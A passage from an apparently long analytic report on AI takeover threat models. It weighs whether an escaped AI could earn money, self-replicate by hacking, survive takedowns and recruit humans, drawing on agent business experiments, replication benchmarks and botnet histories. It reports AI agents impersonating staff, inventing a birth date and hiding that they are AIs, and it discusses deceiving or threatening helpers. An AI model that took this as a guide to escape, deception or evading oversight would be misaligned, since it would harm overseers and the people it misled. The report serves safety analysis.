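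Nobody has shown all of this working together. The paper argues that the parts exist separately, including wallets that need no bank and cloud services that accept cryptocurrency. Its best example of earnings is an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That is about $1.19 an hour, roughly enough to rent one old GPU.

A person's incentive to launch such an agent depends partly on who gets its earnings. In one arrangement, every copy keeps its own earnings and the person who launched the first one gets nothing. In others, the copies share a wallet with the launcher or pay the launcher part of their surplus as a kind of tax. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the launcher to appear first. If so, the first agents to support themselves would have a human backer with a financial interest in their survival, and would therefore start with more than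 minimal assets.

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) built something closer to a working population, though without any AI model in it. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* describes their servers, which share freely licensed videos and use Bitcoin to rent more servers. Each server runs a program that applies a few fixed rules every twelve hours. If the server has less than 30 days of rent in hand, it buys more. If it could pay for a new server and still have about 90 days of rent left, it sets one up and passes on 40 percent of its remaining Bitcoin. When it has less than two days left, it sends its money to the richest server it knows of and lets its lease lapse.

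The program was tested only in simulation, with imitations of the Bitcoin network and the server rental company, and each simulated day took about 22 seconds. In one run, the operator gave the first server €10,000 and the servers earned nothing. They multiplied to 33 within 25 simulated days, and the last one expired on day 153. At €3.27 per server per day, €10,000 buys about 3,060 days of server time in total, so copying without income only divides that time among more machines.

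The second run covered 510 simulated days in about three hours, ending when the host computer crashed. The population stayed between about 40 and 80 servers, with 268 births and 190 deaths. In this run the experimenters supplied the income as well as the first coins. They set the income at ten times the rent, partly because the simulated Bitcoin network lost about half of the payments. More than half of the servers lasted less than 80 days, but a few rich ones produced enough successors to keep the population going. The program also let a "caution" setting vary from parent to child, and less cautious servers reproduced about 50 percent faster while they had income. They did not die sooner when the income stopped, although the pauses may have been too short for their lower caution to matter.

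The experiment shows that the copying part of the loop is easy to automate. The weak point is income, because Dogariu and Pouwelse left it to later work to explain why anyone would pay. Storage on their servers costs about €241 per terabyte a month, roughly ten times the commercial rate. The operator also keeps more control than the word "autonomous" suggests, because every server checks for new code each minute and installs whatever the operator publishes.

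### Agents that have to make a profit

Much of the evidence on whether agents can earn money comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI models by putting them in charge of businesses. In its best-known test, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year, setting prices, paying daily fees and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The score is an average over five runs. The test measures whether a model can keep track of a business over many millions of tokens, but its customers are also simulated.

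Making money from real customers was harder. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* concluded that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. The agents handled small tasks well but planned badly over longer periods, and they often put pleasing customers ahead of making money.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes two phases of a shop in the company's San Francisco office, run by an AI based on its Claude models. In the first, employees talked the AI into selling them tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. In the second, Anthropic used newer models and gave the shopkeeper better tools, such as a record of what it had paid for its stock, and a checklist to follow before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business opened in New York and London. Anthropic also appointed another AI as chief executive to impose discipline,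 but this second AI approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused.

People still stocked the shelves and delivered goods, and they had to complete the shopkeeper's purchases because it could not make payments. Staff also had to step in when it made bad decisions. It was ready to sign a contract for onions that a 1958 US law forbids, and it offered an employee a job as a security guard at well below the legal minimum wage. In June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) of the vending business, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." But his company runs the experiment, and the customers were employees of an AI company who had the machine in their own building. Even so, the improvement within a year suggests that early losses are a poor guide to what later models can do.

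Shops with ordinary customers and bills have done worse. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm under Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, with human baristas and a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that after about a month Mona had spent over $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. It had arranged electricity, permits and job advertisements competently, but it kept forgetting what it had already ordered, and bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Some of the spending was on setting up, but in November *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, running the model alone cost at least as much as the café took in, before wages and ingredients. *A Visit to San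 Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a report reposted on Slashdot, described a shop with no customers and rapid losses.

The closest test of whether an agent can earn money on its own began on 30 November 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Andon Labs had three leading models start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. The agents could choose what to sell, as long as customers could not get the same thing by asking a chatbot. They had to deliver within 24 hours and could not send unsolicited messages. All 15 businesses lost money.

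| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It filed 21 requests for human help and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. Fable found demand for funeral programmes printed the same day and for reports that builders need for energy permits. But all the sales in the test came from Google advertisements, and Fable spent about $1,700 to bring in $698. About 1.7 percent of people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with roughly 4 percent for a typical business run by people.

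Fable's businesses took in an average of $1.81 an hour each, and the average across all 15 was about 72 cents. They spent about $2.37 an hour more than they took in, not counting the cost of running the models. Three days is a short time to judge any new business, and a human founder might well have lost money too. But Andon Labs gave the agents things that an escaped AI would lack, including $1,000 per business, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to accept card payments.

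Agents could instead sell freelance work, where the customer defines the job. The only success rate Qu and colleagues give is from the *Remote Labor Index*, a 2025 test built from real freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design. One of the strongest agents at the time completed 2.5 percent of them to a professional standard. At that rate, an agent pays for 40 attempts for every fee it collects. Models have improved a lot since then, especially at programming, so the current rate is probably higher.

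The evidence on trading is mostly anecdotal, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) collects several of the anecdotes. An agent called Terminal of Truths received a wallet holding a joke cryptocurrency and promoted the currency online, and its holding rose to over $1 million. Another agent, AIxbt, lost $100,000 to an attacker who slipped it a false command. A third sent tokens worth $450,000 while trying to tip somebody $100. Later agents could not count on the gift and publicity that made Terminal of Truths rich. The losses are more relevant to an agent living on a small surplus, since nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment and one mistake could cost it years of savings.

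### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have also tested whether an AI agent can set up a copy of itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of tests called RepliBench, which covers obtaining money, computers and a model's weights, installing a copy, and keeping it running. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial companies require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. On these, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models exceeded 60 percent.

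These are simplified versions of the real tasks, and AISI thinks current models would be unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory. The models did best at obtaining computers and money, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. The tests don't measure profit, and a model can open an account or buy a server without being able to find customers, so these results are consistent with the losses of the cafés and shops.

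In the original RepliBench study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 15 of the 20 tests more than half of the time, but a pass meant succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally hard, a 50 percent chance of passing would require only about a 7 percent chance of success on each attempt.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published by Palisade Research in May 2026, tested the steps together. The experimenters set up a vulnerable computer and told an agent to break in and install a working model there. A run counted as a success when the new copy answered questions. The table shows results for the first target, with and without the runs in which the model refused to take part.

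| Model that did the work | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 33% | 27% |

The Qwen models are open-weight and copied themselves. Claude and GPT could not, because their developers keep the weights private, so they installed a copy of the larger Qwen model instead. Claude's 81 percent therefore measures skill at the task and does not mean that Claude escaped.

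In another experiment, the 27-billion-parameter model copied itself through a chain of machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy attacked the next machine, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Chains were less reliable in the larger set of trials, where the bigger Qwen model had success rates of 19, 9 and 6 percent at successive steps, according to the paper. With one attempt at each step, that model would complete all three steps about once in a thousand tries, though a copy that fails may be able to try again.

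The testers gave the agent its first server, instructions to copy itself and the address of each target. Each target had one easy weakness, no defences and GPUs powerful enough to run the model. Few computers on the internet have such GPUs, and the paper suggests that finding vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. An agent that found them would not need to earn rent, because the machines' owners would pay the bills. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes in the tests, compared with ten days to save the money for one. How long the agent could keep using the machines would depend on how quickly their owners noticed.

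*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, still found a substantial gap between completing parts of the replication process and replicating under realistic constraints. Its assessment of replication relies on two 2025 studies with conflicting results, RepliBench and one that gave agents direct access to the target computer. The Palisade experiment closes part of the gap by including the break-in, but nobody has published a test in which an agent finds its own targets, pays its own costs and keeps its copies running while people try to remove them.

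### Identity checks and competition

An AI could hold money anonymously more easily than it could spend it. Marino and Juels explain that nobody can normally freeze a cryptocurrency like Bitcoin in a wallet if only the owner holds the key. Governments instead regulate the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods, and require exchanges to identify their customers. Some services check poorly or not at all. The rental company on which Dogariu and Pouwelse based their simulation sells ordinary servers for Bitcoin without asking for an email address. Identity checks therefore limit the choice of suppliers and raise the price, but don't prevent anonymous purchases.

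The results also depend on whether the agent will lie. In the test of 15 businesses, Fable refused to enter a false birth date on a form, while Neon invented one twice. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Some of the obstacles that lost these agents sales or slowed them down would not hinder a less scrupulous AI, so the results may understate what it could earn.

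Competition is harder to evade. An escaped copy of a model sells work that customers can also buy from the model's developer, or from thousands of firms that use the same model legally. Those firms can sign contracts, give refunds and get discounts for renting computers long-term. If they compete on price, the price of any job the model can do falls towards the most efficient firm's costs. The escaped copy has higher costs because it rents at retail prices, has to move whenever a host closes its account, and loses some of its money to mistakes. It can therefore lose money on every job even when it has plenty of work.

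Cheaper computing would not necessarily help the agent, since it would lower costs for firms that operate legally as well. The agent also cannot count on cheap GPUs. When models become more useful, companies can earn more from each GPU and will pay more to rent one, as SemiAnalysis observed in 2026. An agent whose model is better at paid work will therefore face higher rent, because other users of that model will bid more for the hardware.

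Copying makes this worse because copies have the same skills and will tend to find the same customers. The 240-hour calculation assumes instead that every copy earns as much as the first. Fable's funeral programmes brought in $338 in three days, and a hundred copies offering them would mostly take business from one another.

This argument is weaker for an AI that is better than anything its competitors can hire. If it could do work that no model on the market could do, it could charge far more than its rent. The early takeover stories assume such an AI. It could lose its advantage once companies released equally good models, so it would have to grow quickly. An AI about as capable as its legal rivals would be left with the work they refuse. Dogariu and Pouwelse reach a similar conclusion about their expensive servers, whose likely customers are people with content that other companies will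 not host.

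## What botnets and cybercrime groups show about starting from nothing

People have become rich from crime with little more than skill and an internet connection. In 2016 three young Americans took control of hundreds of thousands of other people's devices. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from one exchange. People who find takeover stories believable often point to cases like these. They argue that if humans regularly steal hundreds of millions of dollars online, a far more capable AI should find it easier, and could get its first money and computers that way.

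A sceptic can accept the cases but object that a large theft raises an alarm, so the thief has to turn the money into something that could defeat a government before anybody intervenes. The usual reply is that discovery doesn't matter once an AI is too powerful or too widely spread to stop. The histories of real groups give some idea of how far theft can take someone who starts with very little.

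### Millions of computers and little money

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It appeared on 21 November 2008 and used a flaw for which Microsoft had published a fix four weeks earlier, but many owners had not installed the fix. A year later, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, it was on five to thirteen million computers across nearly every country. Nobody knows whether its author was one person, a gang or a state. The author followed security research closely and released four more versions in under five months, adapting them to what defenders had done.

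The only sign of income came in April 2009, when infected computers began installing another group's fake anti-virus software. The worm's author had set it to remove itself less than a month later, which suggested a short rental. The Rendon Group could not establish whether the author made any money from it.

By then, an informal coalition of companies, researchers and internet registries had largely cut the author off from the infected machines. At first this meant blocking 250 internet addresses a day. In early 2009 the author released a version that raised the number to 50,000 a day, in more than 100 countries, and the coalition had less than three weeks to prepare. Nearly a million computers received that version anyway. Members of the coalition still considered it their greatest success that they had kept the author from using the botnet, though they saw the millions of computers left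 infected as their greatest failure. Dark Reading (2012) reported that the worm was on 1.7 million Windows machines at the end of 2011, more than two years after the coalition had disabled the botnet. According to eWeek's *Conficker*, Microsoft was still offering $250,000 for information leading to an arrest.

Infecting a computer is therefore easier than keeping control of it. Some researchers thought the attention had scared off Conficker's author, who could abandon the botnet and lose little. An AI that had moved onto the infected machines would not have that option.

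Mirai infected cameras, routers and video recorders. Its creators, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, were about 20 years old and used it to overwhelm websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al.) reports nearly 65,000 infected devices in the first 20 hours, then a steady 200,000 to 300,000. About two months after Mirai appeared, Jha posted its code on a criminal forum, in what Dark Reading describes as an apparent attempt at plausible deniability. Other criminals then ran competing versions, so the three creators were not solely responsible for the peak of 600,000 devices at the end of November 2016. By the end of February 2017 the total was about 100,000, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*.

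The US Justice Department says that Jha and Norman later infected more than 100,000 devices, mostly in the United States, and used them to fake clicks on advertisements. Court papers quoted by Krebs on Security (2017) put the proceeds at about 200 bitcoin, then worth just over $180,000. That is about $1.80 per device for two or three months of use. At the median H100 rental price, the full amount would rent one eight-GPU server for about nine months.

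All three men pleaded guilty in December 2017. They helped the FBI with other cases, and the court sentenced them to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service and ordered them to repay $127,000, according to the Justice Department's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance*. In a separate case over attacks on Rutgers University, the Justice Department reported that a judge ordered Jha to pay $8.6 million, nearly fifty times what the click fraud had brought in.

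Mirai is the case here closest to starting with almost nothing, since its creators had no known sponsor or staff. However, the devices they took over were cameras and routers, which can send traffic but would be even worse hosts for a large AI model than home computers.

### Selling fake audiences

Criminals earned much more from botnets when they ran them as businesses. Methbot, which operated from September 2014 to December 2016 according to Crowell & Moring's *Is This the "3ve" of the Digital Ad Fraud Age?*, charged for showing advertisements to people who did not exist. It used rented servers and did not depend on infected computers. MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term* describes 2,000 servers and 765,000 leased internet addresses, though MeriTalk gives the number of addresses as more than 650,000. Methbot's operator, Aleksandr Zhukov, also employed programmers,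 as The Drum's *Russian ‘ad fraud king’ convicted of $7m ‘Methbot’ scam* (2021) reports. He had to pay rent and wages from the beginning.

Prosecutors said that Zhukov and his partners stole more than $7 million. MediaPost also writes that the scheme allowed them to sell $3 million to $5 million of advertising a day. At that rate they would have passed $7 million within three days. Intermediaries may have taken some of the difference, and the daily figure may be too high. Early estimates of what a criminal group makes can be hundreds of times larger than what prosecutors later prove.

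A related ring, 3ve, did use infected computers. MeriTalk reports that it loaded advertisements in the background on 1.7 million of them and earned over $29 million. That is about $17 per computer, nearly ten times what Jha and Norman made from each device, though 3ve ran for much longer.

Prosecutors charged eight men over the two schemes in November 2018. The Justice Department's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* put the losses in the tens of millions of dollars. According to MSSP Alert, police had arrested three of the men, in Malaysia, Estonia and Bulgaria, but had not caught the other five. The FBI, Google and about 20 companies then dismantled the network, according to The Record's *"King of fraud" sentenced to 10 years in prison*. Zhukov was sentenced to ten years and ordered to forfeit $3,827,493, according to the Justice Department's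 *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*.

### Emotet and Conti

Emotet started in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. Its operators later sold other criminals access to the computers it had infected. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021, and put the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars. Ukrainian police put it at $2.5 billion. Both figures include what victims spent on repairs, so they don't measure the operators' income, which no court has established. Nobody has published a reliable count of their staff either.

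In January 2021 police from eight countries took control of Emotet's several hundred servers, and Ukrainian police arrested two people. In April an update that the police had sent to infected computers removed Emotet from them. By November 2021 Emotet was back, with help from the operators of TrickBot, another botnet, who had been Emotet's customers. Most of the people who knew how to run Emotet, and their associates, had remained free after the police took the servers.

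The ransomware group Conti also came out of the TrickBot circle, so it did not start from nothing. The FBI estimated that by January 2022 Conti had attacked more than 1,000 victims and received over $150 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that Conti took in at least $180 million in 2021 alone.

More is known about Conti's staff than about any other group's. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, the group announced its support for the Russian government, and a Ukrainian with access to its internal chats published more than a year of them. The journalist Brian Krebs read the messages and found between 65 and 100 salaried workers, many earning $1,000 to $2,000 a month. They had managers, recruiters and a five-day week, and some did not seem to know that they worked for criminals. A hundred people on $2,000 a month would cost $2.4 million a year,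 just over one per cent of $180 million.

Conti could therefore easily afford its staff, but they were still its weakness. Days before the leak, a manager told workers that the boss had disappeared and there was no money for wages, and asked them to take two or three months off. Conti shut down by about May 2022, some two years after it appeared, and many of its members moved to other groups.

### The Bybit theft and the yearly totals

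On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The FBI attributed it to North Korea five days later. It is not known how many people took part. They had the backing of a state that trains and pays its hackers, will not hand them over, and has stolen cryptocurrency for years.

The thieves could not spend the money directly. Bybit's chief executive said in early March that they had converted 83 per cent of it into bitcoin. In April he said that investigators had lost track of about 28 per cent and that exchanges and other companies had frozen less than 4 per cent. Investigators could still trace nearly 70 per cent two months after the theft, but tracing it did not let anyone take it back. Bybit borrowed enough to cover its losses and stayed open.

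A sum like this would solve many of the problems that small earnings leave unsolved for an AI. At the median rental price, $1.5 billion would rent about 50,000 H100s for a year, a quarter of the number that Sable ran on during its night. It would also pay for a $67 million training run more than twenty times over. But the AI would have to find companies willing to sell it that much computing for coins that the FBI had publicly asked everybody to block.

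Chainalysis estimated that thieves took about $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, the latest year with full totals, and that North Korea took about $2 billion of it. Ransomware groups worldwide received about $820 million that year, down from about $1.25 billion in 2023, even though they claimed many more attacks. Their 2025 total was a little over half of what North Korea took in a single day.

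The table compares the cases.

| Case | Start | Size reached | Known income | Staff | Active | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Unknown author or authors | 5–13 million computers | None established | Unknown | New versions for about five months | Defenders cut off the author; no arrest |
| Mirai | Three men aged about 20 | 200,000–300,000 devices before the code's release | About $180,000, from a later botnet | Three | About two months under its authors | Code published, then guilty pleas |
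| Methbot | A gang with rented servers | 2,000 servers | Over $7 million | Hired programmers | 27 months | Operator arrested abroad two years later |
| 3ve | A gang with infected computers | 1.7 million computers | Over $29 million | Among the eight men charged | Until late 2018 | Some arrests; network dismantled |
| Emotet | A program for bank theft | 1.6 million computers in ten months | Unknown | Unknown | 2014 to January 2021, then revived | International takedown, then a return |
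| Conti | An existing criminal circle | Over 1,000 victims | At least $180 million in 2021 | 65–100 on salaries | About two years | Leak, then the group broke up |
| Bybit theft | A state's hackers | One exchange | About $1.5 billion | Unknown | One theft in a long series | No arrests |

How much these groups earned had almost no relation to how many machines they controlled. Conficker, the largest botnet here, has no established income, and the Bybit thieves did not need a large botnet. So a takeover scenario in which an AI infects a billion computers and then becomes wealthy, or the reverse, includes two hard steps, though they may look like one.

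### Who is missing from the record

Police and researchers investigate groups that become large enough to notice, and groups that fail leave few records. Suppose a thousand groups with the necessary skills tried to get rich and seven succeeded. Those seven might look like proof that skill is enough, although each group's chance was under one per cent.

Low odds would matter less to an AI that could try often. If each attempt had a 0.7 per cent chance and the attempts were independent, a hundred attempts would give it about an even chance of at least one success. They would probably not be independent, since copies of one AI would tend to make the same mistakes and defenders would learn from early failures. The record also leaves out some successes. Court papers describe people whom the police identified, and whoever wrote Conficker shows that a careful person can stay hidden for years. Nobody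 can say how many others earned a lot and never attracted attention.

The second weakness is that a state backed the largest thefts. North Korea accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025, by Chainalysis's figures, and its hackers had salaries, equipment and a safe home before they stole anything. Their success is good evidence of how much money someone can steal over the internet, but not of what a lone program could do without that support. Criminals without a state behind them still had bodies and legal identities, and many used tools and contacts that other criminals had already built up.

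Apart from the state and the established gangs, the remaining cases are like Mirai, a botnet whose creators infected hundreds of thousands of devices, made $180,000 and were in court within about a year and a half.

### What holds criminals back, and whether it would hold back an AI

**Spending stolen money** should be easier for an AI than for a person, as long as the amount is small. A criminal wants a house and a car, and so must eventually exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, usually under somebody's real name. An AI mainly wants computing, and could rent a few thousand dollars' worth with cryptocurrency without much trouble. But spending would get harder at about the amount that would start to make an AI dangerous, because few companies can supply thousands of GPUs, and they have good reason to ask where a very large payment came from.

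Wages were a small expense for Conti, so an AI would gain little by not paying them. It would gain more from workers that don't quarrel about a war, go unpaid when the boss disappears, or publish the company's messages. Copies of one AI could probably run a ransomware business with far fewer people, but they would still need someone for any task that requires a body or a legal identity.

Police catch some cybercriminals when they travel abroad, but they cannot arrest an AI this way or imprison it. Five of the eight men charged over Methbot and 3ve were still free when prosecutors announced the case, and a country that does not extradite its citizens can protect such people indefinitely. It would protect an AI only if the AI's computers were there too. Criminals already depend on a small number of hosting companies that ignore complaints, and prosecutors have begun to charge these companies.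 The Justice Department's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* describes charges against two such companies and three men, over crimes that cost victims more than $62 million. An AI that needs a rack of high-end GPUs would have far fewer hosts to choose from than a gang that needs ordinary servers.

Takedowns would probably hurt an AI more than anything else on this list. Emotet's operators survived the loss of their servers. When the security company FireEye took control of the spam botnet Srizbi in late 2008, it could afford to keep control for only about two weeks, and the operators then regained it. In both cases, the operators were outside the network, so they could wait and rebuild when the pressure eased. An AI running on the seized machines could do this only if it had already copied itself elsewhere, so its survival would depend on making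 copies faster than people removed them. Stored copies of its weights would be easy to hide, but they would do nothing until a person or program started them.

Police are also becoming more persistent. In 2023 the FBI removed the botnet Qakbot from about 700,000 computers. Prosecutors later charged its alleged leader, who they say kept attacking companies after that. The Justice Department linked the case to Operation Endgame, a continuing effort by police in several countries to dismantle cybercrime groups.

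Criminals have usually faced a limited response, because they harm many people a little and few of them threaten a state. But Conficker set off an unprecedented defensive effort when it had done hardly any damage, because of what its author might do. Governments that knew an AI was spreading would have much more reason to act, and could take steps they would not take to catch a thief, such as ordering data centres to shut down. On the other hand, most criminals stop when they have enough money or become frightened. An AI might not stop for either reason, and might use everything it stole to get more.

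### Whether AI has the skill

The argument from cybercrime also depends on an AI being at least as good at breaking into computers as the people who do it now. For the best models, this is no longer a distant prospect. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations, spending five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, which had stronger security and, unlike the earlier network, no deliberately planted way in.

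*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into this network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The table gives the typical cost of a success.

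| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. For comparison, $168 would have paid an ordinary Conti worker for two or three days.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that made the test easier than an attack on a real company: AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the models extra access. AISI has also written that its simulated networks have no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. The absence of defenders probably matters most, because fifteen hours is a long time to go unnoticed in a network that a security team is monitoring.

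The missing safeguards matter less for an escaped AI than for a member of the public using the same model, because some safeguards are filters that a company runs around its model, and a copy on a stranger's server would run without them. The set-up error is harder to judge because it is unclear how often the models would have succeeded without the extra access.

Real attacks have changed more slowly than the test results. In September 2026 an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI favoured attackers, but attacks had not yet risen to match the recent record number of software repairs (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November the centre had seen "a marked rise" since September, but it said the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and their tools gave them no ability that a typical criminal lacked (Martin,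 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The AI made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attackers the centre described were people using AI tools, so they could still supply the bank accounts, the contacts and the safe place to live.

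## Getting people to act for an AI with no body

An AI working alone cannot open a bank account, sign a lease or collect a parcel in person, as a criminal using AI tools can, so nearly every takeover story includes at least one human who does such things for it. In the early stories, that person mixes the contents of vials. Other helpers might plug in a server, run laboratory equipment or put their name on a contract. Robots could eventually do the physical work, but somebody would have to buy and receive them, and banks, landlords and courts would still want a person or company to hold responsible.

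Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which the AI agent Mona manages, has run into the need for both human labour and a legal identity. It employs baristas because "There's no API for a coffee maker," as co-founder Lukas Petersson joked at a conference, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. (An API is an interface through which one program operates another.) Mona could sometimes act without a legal identity of its own. It got a police permit for outdoor seating by applying by itself, because the online form did not ask for BankID, Sweden's electronic proof of identity, according to an Andon Labs account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. An AI can therefore sometimes use a person's name without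 that person's help, though this may stop working once somebody checks.

Where it does need help, an AI can pay people, deceive them, threaten them or win them over as sincere followers.

### Paying

An AI with few assets may not have money to pay people, but small errands are cheap. A $40 errand costs as much as two hours on a $20-an-hour server. Trust is the bigger difficulty. A helper paid in advance may not do the job, and an AI without legal standing cannot sue. If the AI pays afterwards, the helper has to trust a stranger who could vanish without paying.

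RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, is meant to let AI agents hire people. People list their skills and location, and agents search the list, assign tasks and pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows an ordinary currency, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. The site has since claimed more than 500,000 registered people in over a hundred countries, heise online's *Rent a human* reports.

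Few people who signed up to RentAHuman seem to have found work. When the site claimed 70,000 people, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles, according to Landes's *Rent-a-Human*. A $40 job collecting a parcel attracted 30 applicants, but nobody completed it. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. Humans also post tasks on the site, some of which are nonsense, so a listing does not prove that an AI wanted anything done. An AI agent also needs a funded wallet to hire through the site, and for now its owner would normally supply the money.

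Andon Labs went further with a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. Luna sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only when an applicant asked. Its stated reason for leaving this out of the listing was that it would put off good candidates.

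An AI can therefore recruit strangers for physical work without meeting them. But Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the wages, so the applicants were joining a registered company with a real shop. The same phone call from an employer with no address or payroll would look like a scam.

Luna was worse at managing people than at hiring them. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and humans at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the San Francisco shopfront. When two visitors came to buy something in June, Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take payment.

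Luna asks "the Board" when it gets stuck, according to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice. An escaped AI would have no board to ask. However, Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the dismissal. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), from December, shows that it now runs on the much stronger Claude Fable 5.2, so it may no longer make some of the same mistakes.

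Staff and customers can also take advantage of an AI they never see, as Anthropic employees did with the company's shopkeeping AI. Later agents have been harder to fool. Before a conference in June 2026, a Fortune editor gave another Andon Labs agent a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior colleagues, but the agent rejected the request.

### Deceiving and threatening

An AI can send thousands of deceptive messages for almost no money. If one person in a thousand agrees to help, it can expect to find a helper after about a thousand messages. But the other 999 people will have seen the offer, and some may report it. The AI's best protection is that most people ignore suspicious messages and few investigators follow up on an isolated one.

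A deceived helper may call the company that supposedly sent the instructions, or notice that the job makes no sense. Each new errand has to fit what the AI said before, so a lie that works for an afternoon may not last a month. A helper who discovers the truth can report what happened and has a reason to do so.

To threaten someone, an AI needs leverage, such as stolen files. Victims do as little as they can, and every demand gives them more evidence to take to the police. Some refuse, which may be why ransomware gangs' income has fallen even as they claim more attacks. A threat might get an AI a password or a single payment, but a frightened technician would be a poor choice to run a laboratory for months, because they could sabotage the work on any day.

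### How persuasive AI is

The best evidence on whether an AI could talk people into things comes from experiments on political opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison with skilled humans, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants in the main experiments rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table gives the shift in opinion relative to the control group, in percentage points.

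| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The humans had good incentives to do well, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the three skilled groups. Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then shifted opinion by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI.

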